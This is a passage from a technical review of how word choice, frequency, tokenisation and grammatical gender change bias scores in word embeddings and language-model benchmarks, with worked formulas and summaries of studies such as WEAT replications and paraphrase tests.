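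| Target words | Attribute words | Gap | Effect size | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | "Door" is more male |
| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | "Door" is more female |
| dog / cat | masculine / feminine | 0.063 | 2 | "Dog" is more male |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2 | "Dog" is more female |

The last row has the maximum effect size even though the gap is almost zero. WEAT also gives a p-value of 0 for all four rows, because two target words can be divided in only two ways, and the reversed division gives a smaller difference.

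The other part of the argument, about word frequency, needs stronger assumptions. The embeddings must come from GloVe or skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), two common methods for learning static vectors, and must reproduce the co-occurrence statistics of the training text perfectly. If a target word w is neutral between the attribute words x and y, its vector has the same inner product with both. (An inner product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, and a vector's length depends on how frequent the word is. Unless the inner products are zero, the two cosines are equal only if x and y are equally frequent.

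For example, suppose both inner products are 2 and the vectors of w, x and y have lengths 4, 4 and 5 (made-up numbers). The cosines are 2/16 = 0.125 and 2/20 = 0.10, so a neutral word gets an association score of 0.025. That is half the original gap in the police example above.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, reply that using at least eight words per list reduces these problems. Longer lists prevent the automatic effect size of 2 and reduce the influence of one odd word. They don't necessarily remove the effect of frequency, since all the unpleasant words could be rarer than the pleasant ones.

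Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different measure, the relational inner product association. It takes the direction from one attribute word to the other and calculates the inner product of the target word with that direction:

association of w = w · (x − y) / length of (x − y)

Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" should make little difference to this score, as long as the difference between the two words has roughly the same direction in both pairs. Some pairs may not meet this condition. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may not match the one between "man" and "woman".

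### Word frequency

Embeddings don't reproduce the training text perfectly, but experiments still show that word frequency affects gender bias scores. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia for *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023). Each word kept its frequency but lost its normal context, so any gender association in embeddings trained on the shuffled text had to come from frequency. They shuffled the text five times and averaged the scores.

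Frequent target words still scored as male in both SGNS and GloVe embeddings, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe embeddings, rare words scored as female. A translator who replaces a common word with a rare one could therefore change the gender score even if the two words appeared in exactly the same contexts.

The likely cause is that the male attribute words are more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this text and "she" 3.5 million. "Man" is almost twice as common as "woman", although Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed that such pairs are roughly balanced.

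Valentini and colleagues also tested a score that counts directly how often words occur near each other:

score of w = log [P(w | female words nearby) / P(w | male words nearby)]

This score leaned slightly male at all word frequencies but did not clearly vary with frequency. It is noisy for rare words. It also doesn't count indirect evidence, such as two words appearing in similar contexts, so a tester may need to list several near-synonyms to capture an association.

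In a related experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of a single attribute word. For *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, they deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" kept nearly its original frequency. In GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". In SGNS embeddings, the change mainly affected frequent target words. They found similar distortions when they compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor".

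The largest cut made "he" more than a thousand times rarer, which is probably a bigger difference in frequency than exists between most near-synonyms. But a colloquial word and a formal one could plausibly differ tenfold, which is close to the smallest cut in the experiment.

### Grammatical gender

Nouns of the same grammatical gender appear with the same articles and adjective endings, so their vectors become more alike. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan measured this effect in FastText embeddings, another type of static embedding, for five languages. They paired inanimate nouns that are close in meaning but opposite in gender, such as the Italian words for "molecule" (feminine) and "atom" (masculine). They put the feminine nouns in one target list and the masculine nouns in the other, and compared both lists with words such as "mother" and "father".

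The effect sizes ranged from 1.55 to 1.85, even though the nouns in each pair had similar meanings. A translator may face a similar choice between two near-synonyms of different genders, such as Icelandic "lögga" and "lögreglumaður", although Icelandic was not among the five languages.

To remove the signal, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan trained a classifier to tell masculine from feminine nouns, using 6,000 inanimate nouns. The classifier finds the direction g that best separates the two groups of vectors. They then subtracted the part of every word's vector that lies along this direction:

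w′ = w − (w · g) g

One round lowered the classifier's accuracy from above 96% to about 75%, so the researchers trained a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeated the procedure until accuracy reached 50%, the same as guessing. They then ran the tests again. In the table, positive scores on the science and career tests mean that the embeddings link men with science or careers, and women with the humanities or family.

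| Language | Grammatical gender, before → after | Science and humanities, before → after | Career and family, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
| German | 1.55 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | 1.79 → 0.58 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| Polish | 1.85 → 1.34 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | 1.83 → 1.23 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

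The stereotyped associations became stronger in all ten comparisons, by 0.24 on average. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan conclude that grammatical gender had been masking part of the bias. This happened partly because the humanities lists contained more masculine nouns than the science lists, which pulled the score against the stereotype. A translator who chose nouns of other genders might have obtained different initial scores.

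The evidence for the science test is weaker than the table suggests. After the correction, only the German result was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The effect size for the Spanish word "fuerza" (strength), which is grammatically feminine, fell from 1.0 towards female to almost zero, so no male stereotype emerged.

The method also left much of the grammatical gender signal in Polish and Spanish, and it assumes only two genders, although German and Polish also have a neuter. In Polish, it raised the effect size from 0.71 to 1.19 on a test unrelated to gender, which compares musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that the embeddings had improved, but the increase also shows that removing grammatical gender can affect other scores.

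### One new word in a sentence pair

In sentence benchmarks, a near-synonym changes the score mainly through its probability. Kumar converts the probabilities of two sentences into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the average log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and the counter-stereotyped sentence. The score is 0.5 when a and b are equal.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both sentences have 10 tokens and that their average log-probabilities per token are −2.0 and −2.1. The score is 0.525, which slightly favors the stereotype. A translator then uses a rarer synonym in the first sentence, which lowers its total log-probability by 2 nats (natural-log units) and makes it about 7.4 times less probable. Its average falls by 2/10 to −2.2, and the score drops to 0.475. The counter-stereotyped sentence now has the higher average, so a benchmark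 that counts which sentence scores higher would also record the opposite result.

The lower probability isn't necessarily a flaw in the model. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases carry different amounts of information, so we shouldn't expect a model to give them equal probabilities. The difference becomes a problem for a bias score when the word choice lowers the probability of only one of the two sentences.

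If both sentences contain the synonym, most of the cost cancels. Take "The cop was violent" and "The cop was gentle", and a model that reads from left to right. The words "The", "cop" and "was" have the same probability in both sentences, so the difference in total log-probability is

log P(violent | The cop was) − log P(gentle | The cop was)

The probability of "cop" itself has disappeared from the calculation. "Cop" still affects how strongly the model expects "violent" or "gentle" to follow, so a difference in connotation or register can change the score. Two other effects can also remain:

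- If the shared word comes after the contrast word, as in "the violent cop" and "the gentle cop", its probability can differ between the sentences.
- If the sentences have different lengths, averaging leaves part of the cost behind. A loss of 2 nats lowers the average by 0.20 in a sentence of 10 tokens, but by only 0.17 in one of 12.

Changing the contrast word affects the score more directly. If a translator replaces "violent" with "brutal", only the first term of the formula changes, and the difference in frequency between the two words becomes part of the score. Kumar also warns of a programming error that leaves the first token of a continuation unscored. If the continuations differ only in their first word, "He" or "She", this error omits that word's probability.

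A second pair of sentences can cancel some of the effect of a contrast word. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to "good at math" and "bad at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". For "good at math", the average log-probabilities were −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", a difference of −0.33. For "bad at math", they were −3.26 and −2.78, a difference of −0.48. Taken separately, these differences seem to show that the model links girls both with being good at math and with being bad at it.

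Stepanova and colleagues therefore subtract the second difference from the first:

−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

The positive result means that the model links "good at math" with boys more than it does "bad at math". Across the models and four languages tested, between 17% and 30% of stereotypes showed the same contradiction as the example. The subtraction would also help with near-synonyms for a group. If "cop" made every continuation less probable than "police officer" did by the same amount, the difference would cancel. It would not cancel if "cop" fit one of the two continuations better because that continuation was also colloquial.

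### Split words, averages and sums

Near-synonyms can also differ in how many tokens a model splits them into. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how a split affects probability. The program that splits text into tokens builds its vocabulary by adding pieces in ranked order until it reaches a fixed number. Pieces just above and just below the cut-off are similar in most respects, but only those above it get their own token. By comparing them, the researchers estimated that splitting a piece in two lowers its log-probability by about 1 nat in models with 850 million parameters, making it about 2.7 times less probable. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the drop was up to 2.88 nats, or a factor of about 17.

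Whether this lowers the score depends on whether the tester sums or averages the tokens' log-probabilities. In the invented example, the sentences had totals of −20 and −21, each over 10 tokens. Suppose a near-synonym in the first sentence lowers its total by 1 nat and adds a token, giving −21 over 11 tokens. If the tester uses sums, the two sentences now tie and the score is 0.5. If the tester uses averages, the score rises from 0.525 to 0.548, because the first sentence's average rises from −2.0 to −1.91 even though the sentence has become less probable.

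Averaging log-probability over tokens can over-correct for length because the second part of a word is often easy to predict from the first. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports this for English verbs. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average log-probability than their one-token plural forms. *Under the Influence* (2026) concludes that sums favour shorter sentences, while averages replace this bias with one that depends on how the tokeniser splits words, for example when it splits "only" in two but keeps "even" whole. Neither method is right for every pair, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark of Romanian grammar, notes that adjusting for length or frequency can change the results of sentence-pair tests.

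Averaging also dilutes a one-word difference in a long sentence. The Hindi continuations in Kumar's data were longer than the English ones, so averaging made the models look more neutral in Hindi. The averaged scores lay 0.08 from the neutral value of 0.5 in Hindi and 0.12 in English. With summed log-probabilities, the distances were 0.39 in Hindi and 0.35 in English.

Masked models have a different problem with split words. If the tester hides only the second part of a word, the model can often guess it from the first, so the word's score comes out too high. *AmchiBias* (2026), a benchmark in English and Konkani, corrects the score by hiding each part of a word together with all the parts of that word to its right.

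Token counts can matter for names too. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) links a model's unequal treatment of first names to both demographic attributes and the number of tokens in each name. A test based on names may therefore partly measure how the tokeniser splits them.

Multi-word terms affect scores much as split words do. "Officer" is easy to predict after "police", so replacing "cop" with "police officer" can raise a sentence's average log-probability even if "police officer" is no more probable overall. In WEAT, averaging the vectors of "police" and "officer" can exaggerate an association. Suppose, for example, that both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity to each other is 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.20 to an attribute word. The averaged vector's similarity is 0.23, because averaging shortens the vector and cosine similarity divides by its length.

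However, length and frequency explain only a small part of the score changes in translated benchmarks. Kumar found that they explained between 5% and 12% of the variation in how much each item's score changed between English and seven other languages, although the figures for Korean and Swahili include only length because frequency data were unavailable. The comparison covers whole machine translations, so the remaining variation could come from other changes in wording or from real differences in what the models associate with each group.

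## How far scores move when word lists are replaced

The formulas above give the effect of a new word once we know its association score. To see how much scores change in practice, researchers have kept the embeddings fixed and replaced the word lists. Two lists for the same group usually differ in more than near-synonyms. For example, one may contain "mother" where the other has "actress". The changes reported here therefore reflect both which concepts a list includes and which word it uses for each. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used static embeddings or early language models such as BERT.

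### Six lists of words for women

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, often without checking whether the words suited the new texts. For one paper, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list used.

They trained SGNS embeddings on four collections of English text: 8,888 New York Times articles from 2016, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography. For each collection, they trained on 20 random resamples of the documents and averaged the results to limit the influence of unusual documents.

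In one test, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether women appear in a worse light in romance reviews or in history and biography reviews. They took six lists of female words from earlier papers and measured how close each was to the average vector of WEAT's unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results varied widely for the history and biography reviews. The genres differed clearly with some lists but not significantly with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list.

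Some of this variation comes from differences in what the lists cover rather than how they are worded. One list begins "woman, women, she, her" and another begins "lady, nun, heroine, actress". A third contains jobs stereotyped as female, such as "nanny", instead of words that directly name women.

A second measure, coherence, comes closer to the effect of register and frequency. It tests how well two opposed lists separate. The tester subtracts the average vector of one list from that of the other, ranks the whole vocabulary by similarity to the resulting direction, and compares the average ranks of the two lists:

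coherence = |average rank of list 1 − average rank of list 2|, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

In the Wikipedia embeddings, a female list with "sister", "mother" and "aunt" and a male list with "brother", "father" and "uncle" had a coherence of 0.909. Another pair of lists for the same two groups scored 0.375. Its female list included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches", and its male list included "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards". "Sororal" means "sisterly" but is rare and formal, which probably explains part of the drop. "Witches" and "wizards" add magic to a comparison about gender.

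The lowest score, 0.050, came from lists of surnames for Black and white Americans that both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Translation can create the same kind of overlap when two contrasting English words translate to the same word, as "he" and "she" do in Finnish.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested a method for finding one direction shared by the differences between paired words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". When they shuffled the gender pairs, no single direction stood out. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", one direction accounted for more of the variation than before, so the pairing that looks obvious to a person doesn't always fit the embeddings best.

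The code for these experiments was not public, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rewrote it from the paper's description and emails with Antoniak. In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), they report the same wide variation between the six female lists and the same sensitivity to pairing. They only partly reproduced Antoniak and Mimno's finding that one direction explains less of the variation when the two opposed lists are similar to each other (r = −0.67 for artificial lists in the Wikipedia embeddings). The trend appeared again in the Wikipedia and New York Times embeddings, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the two sets of Goodreads reviews.

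### Short lists and long ones

WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant lists contain 25 words each. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2019) compared these 50 words with 16 other collections of positive and negative words, including one of 3,623. He tested seven pretrained embedding models for associations with gender, ethnicity, age, religion, politics and other categories.

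The collections mostly produced similar bias scores, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.84. But WEAT's words produced different results in some tests. In one comparison of male and female words, they showed no association, while the other collections tended to show a link between women and positive words. In a test of religious faith, WEAT's words showed a bias against faith, while most of the others showed a mild bias against lack of faith.

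Scores from two collections can correlate highly because the collections agree on which associations are strong, but differ on the direction of the weak ones. A longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. The collection of 3,623 words showed no substantial bias against common nouns for African Americans, while many of the others showed a slight negative bias.

Rozado also deleted a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words from the lists that defined the groups, repeating each deletion 500 times. Removing 25% made almost no difference. Larger cuts often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them.

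This suggests that removing a few words from a moderately long list changes scores little, but it doesn't show how much the choice of one particular list matters. Rozado reports averages over the 500 repetitions and seven models, so we can't see how much scores differed between individual shortened lists. Deleting words is also a milder change than replacing them, because a list of neutral terms stays neutral when shortened. If a translator replaced those terms with slang, every word could shift in the same direction.

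### Swapping one pair of gender words

The English experiment closest to a choice between near-synonyms replaces "she" and "he" with pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "gal" and "guy". In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations with ten such pairs, one pair at a time, using embeddings trained on Google News. Their three measures were WEAT's difference in cosine similarity, with a single word in each attribute list; the relational inner product association; and a neighbourhood measure that counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. For each measure, they used a version of kappa for more than two raters to check whether the ten pairs gave the same direction of bias. They also counted how often changing the pair moved a score by at least one standard deviation, estimated from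 the scores of about 48,000 common words.

| Measure | Agreement on direction (kappa) | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in cosine similarity | 0.45 | 69% |
| Relational inner product association | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood measure | 0.29 | 71% |

With the first two measures, all ten word pairs gave the same direction of bias for only about a quarter of the occupations. With the neighbourhood measure, they did so for fewer than 15%. On the relational measure, "surgeon" leaned male when the pair was "she" and "he" but female when it was "woman" and "man".

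Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the direction of bias for 91 of the 320 occupations on the same measure. Ethayarajh and colleagues had given this replacement as an example that should make little difference. The differences between the two words' vectors in each pair point in similar but not identical directions. Across the ten pairs in the main experiment, their average cosine similarity was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is far closer than chance, but an occupation near neutral can still fall on the male side of one direction and the female side of another.

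Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of neutral, clearly opposite words were the most stable. They note that "gal" and "guy" are more casual than "she" and "he". Capitalizing "gal" and "guy" changed the results so much that agreement with the lower-case pair was 0.03 on the cosine measure, barely better than chance, compared with 0.65 for "she" and "he". This may be because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names.

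The choice of word pair also affected how well the scores matched known stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues scored 58 words for traits classed as masculine or feminine in a 1970s psychological questionnaire, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". On the cosine measure, agreement with the questionnaire was 0.35 with the pair "she" and "he" but 0.07 with "woman" and "man".

Some of the ten pairs are not near-synonyms of the others. "Mother" and "father" add parenthood, and "Mary" and "John" are names. If a tester chose only between close alternatives, the scores would probably be more stable than the overall agreement suggests, although the result for "surgeon" reversed with two of the most ordinary pairs.

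### Why averages can be reliable when single pairs are not

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained SGNS and GloVe embeddings on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, and tested 23 pairs of gender words. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing that is high when the items of a test rise and fall together. The set of gender pairs mostly reached 0.7, the conventional threshold for acceptable consistency, as did most of the WEAT target lists they tested.

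The two studies are compatible, because alpha describes a whole set and not its members. If all k items have equally spread scores and an average correlation of r with one another, then

alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation is only about 0.09. With a target list of eight words, the average correlation must be about 0.23. An average over many pairs can therefore be reliable even when any two pairs often disagree. This is a good reason to use several near-synonyms in a bias test, since a score based on just one lacks the reliability of an average.

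Reliability also depended on the training text. WEAT's list of mathematics words was consistent in embeddings trained on a Reddit forum about science, but in embeddings trained on a forum about history, its consistency was low and varied widely with the training method and the scoring rule.

Du and colleagues also trained each type of embedding 32 times with different random starting values. Most words kept similar scores, so chance in training probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between pairs. Rare words were less stable. In one set of embeddings, only 0.1% of words in the full vocabulary had poor reliability, but that was about ten times the share among 10,000 common words. A translator who picks an unusual synonym may therefore get a score that is harder to reproduce.

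### Lists written by native speakers

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño carried out the most extensive replacement of lists across languages. Partly because of problems like those with "hoja" and "violín", they asked native speakers to write new lists instead of translating the English ones. Each volunteer wrote down 25 items in each of six categories: flowers, insects, musical instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things. The words had to be common in the volunteer's own culture.

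One person's answers form a set, which is enough to run WEAT's tests of flowers against insects and instruments against weapons. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño chose these tests because they expected people everywhere to prefer flowers to insects and instruments to weapons. If they are right, large differences between languages are more likely to come from the words, the training text or the model than from culture.

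They collected 112 sets in 26 languages and used 82 of them, in nine languages. German and Italian had 24 sets each, Croatian 12, Spanish 10 and English 5, while Arabic, Catalan, Russian and Turkish had one or two. They ran all 82 on 16 types of embedding, some static and some from early language models, including multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They trained one group of embeddings themselves on the same amount of web text in each language, about 1.7 billion words.

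To estimate how much a result depended on particular words, they used a method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw words at random from each of the four lists in a test, putting each word back after drawing it, until the new list is as long as the old one. The new flower list might contain "rose" twice and "tulip" not at all.
2. Calculate the effect size with the new lists.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

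If the range of scores includes zero, the result is compatible with no bias. A wide range means that a few words strongly influence the score. The method only reshuffles the listed words, so it can't show how a synonym that nobody listed would have changed the score.

In the embeddings that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained themselves, the original English WEAT lists for flowers and insects had an effect size of 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 1.6. The five sets of lists by American English speakers had a median effect size of 0.9, and the bootstrap range included zero for three of them. A tester using one of those three would have found no clear sign that the same embeddings favour flowers over insects.

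The table compares the existing word lists (the original for English, translations for the other languages) with lists written by native speakers, for the five languages with the most sets. The range for the native speakers' sets comes from ranking each set's score.

| Language | Existing list: effect size (95% range) | Native speakers' sets: median effect size (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| English (5 sets) | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.6) | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.0) |
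| German (24 sets) | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.4) | 0.4 (0.0 to 0.9) |
| Spanish (10 sets) | 1.3 (0.6 to 1.6) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.3) |
| Croatian (12 sets) | 0.9 (0.1 to 1.5) | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| Italian (24 sets) | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.4) | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.1) |

The existing lists produce higher scores than the native speakers' lists in all five languages. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found the same tendency in most other comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. German scores slightly higher than Croatian with the existing lists but clearly lower with the native speakers' lists.

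España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's main conclusion is that a translated list behaves like a single draw from the many lists that speakers of a language could have written. Its score may be high or low by chance, and a tester can't tell which without other lists. When two languages are compared with one list each, the result therefore includes chance variation from both lists. Across all nine languages, the existing lists gave effect sizes from 0.4 to 1.5, while the medians of the native speakers' sets ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. The researchers take the smaller spread as a sign that averaging removes some of the chance variation.

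I would expect exactly this pattern if luck mattered, but the evidence for it is thinner than the conclusion suggests.

Across the five languages in the table, the native speakers' medians vary more (0.4 to 1.0) than the scores of the existing lists (0.9 to 1.3). Four of the other languages have only one or two sets, which leaves little to average. In the table, the existing English and German lists score above the ranges of the native speakers' sets, although España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño write that the existing lists always score within those ranges. The English list may not be typical, because psychologists compiled it from the answers of many students.

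In the same data, an explanation that fit a few lists failed when more were added. With the nine existing lists, the difference in frequency between pleasant and unpleasant words explained about half of the variation in effect size for flowers and insects (R² = 0.493). When España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño added the 82 new sets, this difference explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.001). Word frequency can distort scores, as the experiments with shuffled text showed, but it does not account for the differences between these lists.

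The effects in vectors from the language models were mostly close to zero, so the choice of list could determine whether an effect was positive or negative. In the input layer of XLM-RoBERTa, the effects for the five English sets ranged from −0.7 to 0.4, with a median of −0.1.

All these ranges probably overstate the effect of choosing between near-synonyms. The volunteers picked different flowers and different pleasant things, whereas a translator translating "cop" can choose only among words for a police officer.

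### Human and machine translations

Mukherjee and colleagues compared translations more directly in WEATHub, their version of WEAT for 24 languages. Native speakers checked and corrected Google Translate's output. They also supplied masculine and feminine forms where a language has them, and added five words per category that suited their own language. The Danish annotator, for example, added "chamomile" and "rose hip" to the flowers.

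For the main comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues left out these additional words and used the same grammatical gender in both versions. The human translations gave the larger effect size more often, including in all six Korean tests. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that machine translation alone may not be enough to measure bias.

A larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate one, though. In their German example, the gender bias was statistically significant with Google's translations but lost significance when the list combined human translations, gendered forms and language-specific words. A tester could have reported a gender bias in German or no clear evidence of one, depending on the list.

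The German result doesn't isolate the effect of near-synonyms, because three things changed at once. The corrections may have replaced wrong translations as well as awkward ones, the gendered forms changed the balance of masculine and feminine nouns, and the new words added things that weren't on the English list. Any of these could have removed the significant result. A tester would have to make the changes one at a time to find out which did.

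Mukherjee and colleagues also report "bias sensitivity", the average variance of the cosine distances between words within each list. They used it to choose among ten ways of extracting word vectors, assuming that a method with more varied distances will respond more to changes in the lists. Despite its name, it does not measure how much scores depend on wording, because they did not calculate it by replacing words and comparing the bias scores. A method could have a high value and still give nearly the same score for a list with "flic" as for one with "policier".

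### Newer models

Few studies seem to have repeated these experiments directly on recent models. The closest is *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), which tests masked models such as BERT. It compares a full set of 94 pairs of gendered words with a subset of seven common pairs, such as "daughter" and "son". With the subset, the bias scores fell and a couple of results lost significance, while the effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper describes the method as "slightly sensitive" to the words used. However, the subset is a shorter list of similar words, so the comparison doesn't show how scores change with words in another register.

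WEAT is still in use. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text for Indian languages, checks that text for bias with hand-made lists of about 18 to 20 words. But researchers increasingly measure associations by prompting a model instead of examining its vectors, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025).

Prompted tests still need word lists. In the LLM Word Association Test, the tester gives a model a list of words and asks it to put one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score as

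score = share of the first list paired as the stereotype predicts + share of the second list paired as the stereotype predicts − 1

Suppose a model pairs 8 of 10 career words with "Ben" and 9 of 10 family words with "Julia". The score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. If a near-synonym replaces one career word and the model's other choices stay the same, the score can change by at most 0.1. Replacing "Ben" could change it much more, because the name is an option for every word.

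*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies this test to GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and several open models. Its three pilot studies varied the randomness of the answers, the structure of the prompt and the instructions about perspective.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment that replaces a whole set of phrasings. A language model writes positive and negative versions of a concept, such as an applicant's ability in Spanish, and the researchers measure how these affect decisions in a hiring task. They generated the phrasings three times for each of nine concepts and kept the roughly 1,336 inputs the same. The estimated effects had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across the three sets. That is small in absolute terms, but so were some of the effects. For Spanish ability, the estimates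 were 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the largest was nearly four times the smallest.

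## How far scores move when sentences are reworded in one language

When a tester rewords an English item, the model and the language stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the new words. Comparing an English item with its French translation can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the language changes too. If two English versions of a test differ by five points, a five-point gap between the English and French versions could come from wording alone. The gap that rewording produces within one language is the noise floor, and Kumar estimates one from reworded English items.

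English rewordings can't reproduce every choice a translator faces. For example, English words for a police officer don't differ in grammatical gender, as the Icelandic "lögga" and "lögreglumaður" do. Rewording may also change a sentence's meaning slightly, in which case part of the change in score is justified.

### Early warnings

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that many bias scores for BERT-type models depend heavily on word lists and sentence templates (sentences with slots to fill). A year later, two teams reworded the templates.

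Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 variants of seven templates and checked whether a model still rated the sentiment of sentences about men and women differently. Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from the original template. In nine of those, the model no longer rated sentences about men significantly more positively. But the variants mixed synonyms with changes of tense, voice and punctuation, so we can't tell how many of the 13 were due to synonyms.

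Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested synonyms separately. They used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences, built from 120 templates, that test whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must make all future payments on time. If a model links "he" to the engineer but "she" to the client, the mismatch counts as evidence of gender bias. The researchers replaced words in every template by hand, for example "future" with "upcoming". The share of mismatches changed most in a model built on Longformer, rising from 9.16% to 12.08%.

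The share rose in all five models, but by at most seven of the 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences. The remaining third of the sentences use a neutral pronoun. The synonyms broke a tie between two models but otherwise didn't change the ranking. Some replacements were not synonyms. In one sentence, flossing to avoid gum disease became brushing to avoid cavities.

### Paraphrases in four languages

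Stepanova and colleagues collected many more wordings of each stereotype. They started from a dataset of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages and chose English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Their scoring method requires the group to come before the trait, which left 158 to 194 stereotypes per language. Two language models wrote up to 20 paraphrases of each, and about 10 per stereotype passed automatic checks.

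Native speakers accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of a sample of paraphrases, depending on the language. The sets still include changes in connotation as well as neutral ones. For example, one paraphrase of "Women talk a lot" was "Women chatter constantly", and "chatter" is more dismissive than "talk".

For each paraphrase, the language models also wrote an opposite trait, such as "are quiet and reserved" for "chatter constantly". Stepanova and colleagues then calculated probabilities with nine models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The nine included base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

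#### What the second contrast cancels

In the earlier math example, "good at math" scored 0.33 lower after "Boys" than after "Girls", and "bad at math" scored 0.48 lower. To see what subtracting one difference from the other does, we can split the average log-probability of a trait a after a group g into three parts:

x(g, a) = r(a) + l(g) + f(g, a)

Here r(a) is how probable the trait's wording is in general, l(g) is how much the group word raises or lowers every trait, and f(g, a) is how well the group and the trait fit together. The first subtraction compares two groups with the same trait, so r(a) cancels. The second compares the results for the two traits, so l(g) cancels too. What remains, for groups G and G′ and opposite traits A and A′, is

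[f(G, A) − f(G′, A)] − [f(G, A′) − f(G′, A′)]

In the example, the values for the two traits are 0.405 higher on average with "Girls" than with "Boys". The rise is 0.075 below this average for "good at math" and 0.075 above it for "bad at math", and the difference between the two rises is the final score of 0.15.

A rare word for the trait therefore does little harm, because both groups appear with the same word. A colloquial word for the group also does little harm if it lowers the probability of every trait equally. Three effects of wording remain:

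- **Matching register.** "Cops" may fit "dodgy" better than "trustworthy" simply because "cops" and "dodgy" are both informal.
- **Connotation.** If texts use "chatter" mainly about women, the word adds an association that "talk" lacks.
- **Length.** Stepanova and colleagues divide each trait's log-probability by its number of tokens. Suppose a group word lowers the total for any trait by 2 nats. The average then falls by 0.5 for a trait of four tokens and by 0.25 for an opposite of eight. The remaining 0.25 is larger than the whole score in the math example.

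The opposite is also one more choice of words. "Bad at math" and "hopeless at math" could give different results.

Without the second contrast, the outcome can depend on which trait the item's author happened to write, as it did for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes.

#### A score without a direction

Stepanova and colleagues recommend a different score for comparing languages and models. It first turns the two log-probabilities for each group into a share:

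q(g) = e^x(g, A) / [e^x(g, A) + e^x(g, A′)]

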